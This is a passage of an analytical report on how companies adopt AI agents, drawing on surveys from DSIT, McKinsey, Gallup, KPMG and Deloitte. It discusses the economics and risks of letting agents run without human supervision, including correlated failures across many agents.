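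These barriers matter only to companies that want agents in the first place. The most common reasons British businesses gave DSIT for not adopting AI were that they had not identified a need for it and that they lacked the skills. About half did not consider it relevant to them. A small roofing firm may be right that AI isn't relevant to it, and better models won't necessarily change that view.

Other factors encourage adoption. Coding agents let companies build software they would otherwise buy. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisation had decided against a purchase because it could build the product or feature itself. Some businesses that DSIT interviewed had adopted AI mainly because they mistakenly believed everyone else had. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times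 a week, though enthusiastic teams may also make their managers more supportive.

Some of the push to use agents may increase use without producing much work. In June, KPMG asked leaders about "token-maxxing", in which companies reward staff for consuming tokens and rank them on leaderboards, and 41% said they would consider it. An employee could climb such a leaderboard by having an agent rewrite the same report all night, which the supplier would record as heavy use.

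### Supervised and unattended agents

Usage records and surveys strongly support the forecast that companies will use more agents, and it would take a large rise in cost or a serious accident to reverse the trend. But there is hardly any track record to support a forecast that companies will let agents work unsupervised.

Most forecasts don't clearly distinguish agents that people supervise closely from agents that run mostly unattended. Deloitte found that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be "largely autonomous" within four years, with people mainly in an oversight role. That role could mean approving every order before it goes out or checking a dashboard once a week. In KPMG's January release, 44% of leaders expected agents to lead particular projects alongside human team members within two to three years. Neither result is a forecast that agents will run for weeks without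 supervision.

Businesses are currently cautious about using AI without human oversight. In 2025, only 2% of the British businesses in DSIT's survey that used AI applied no human checking to its output, though this mostly concerned text generation. By September 2026, 49% of the large US companies KPMG surveyed had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions alone.

If an employee's check costs $5 and an agent has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake, leaving the agent unattended saves money on any task where a mistake would cost less than $250. If the chance falls to 0.5%, the limit rises to $1,000. This suggests that companies would first hand over jobs where mistakes are inexpensive and reversible, such as testing whether a server is running, and add jobs with costlier mistakes as models improve. Using a second model to review the agent's actions could speed this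 up, because each check would cost a few cents instead of $5.

However, the rule treats each mistake as a separate event. A thousand agents running on one model might all misread the same invoice in the same way at the same time, which a thousand employees rarely would. Each task could then fall under the limit while the losses all occurred at once. A company deciding whether to leave its agents unattended therefore needs to know whether they fail in the same way, which few of these surveys cover, as well as how often they fail.
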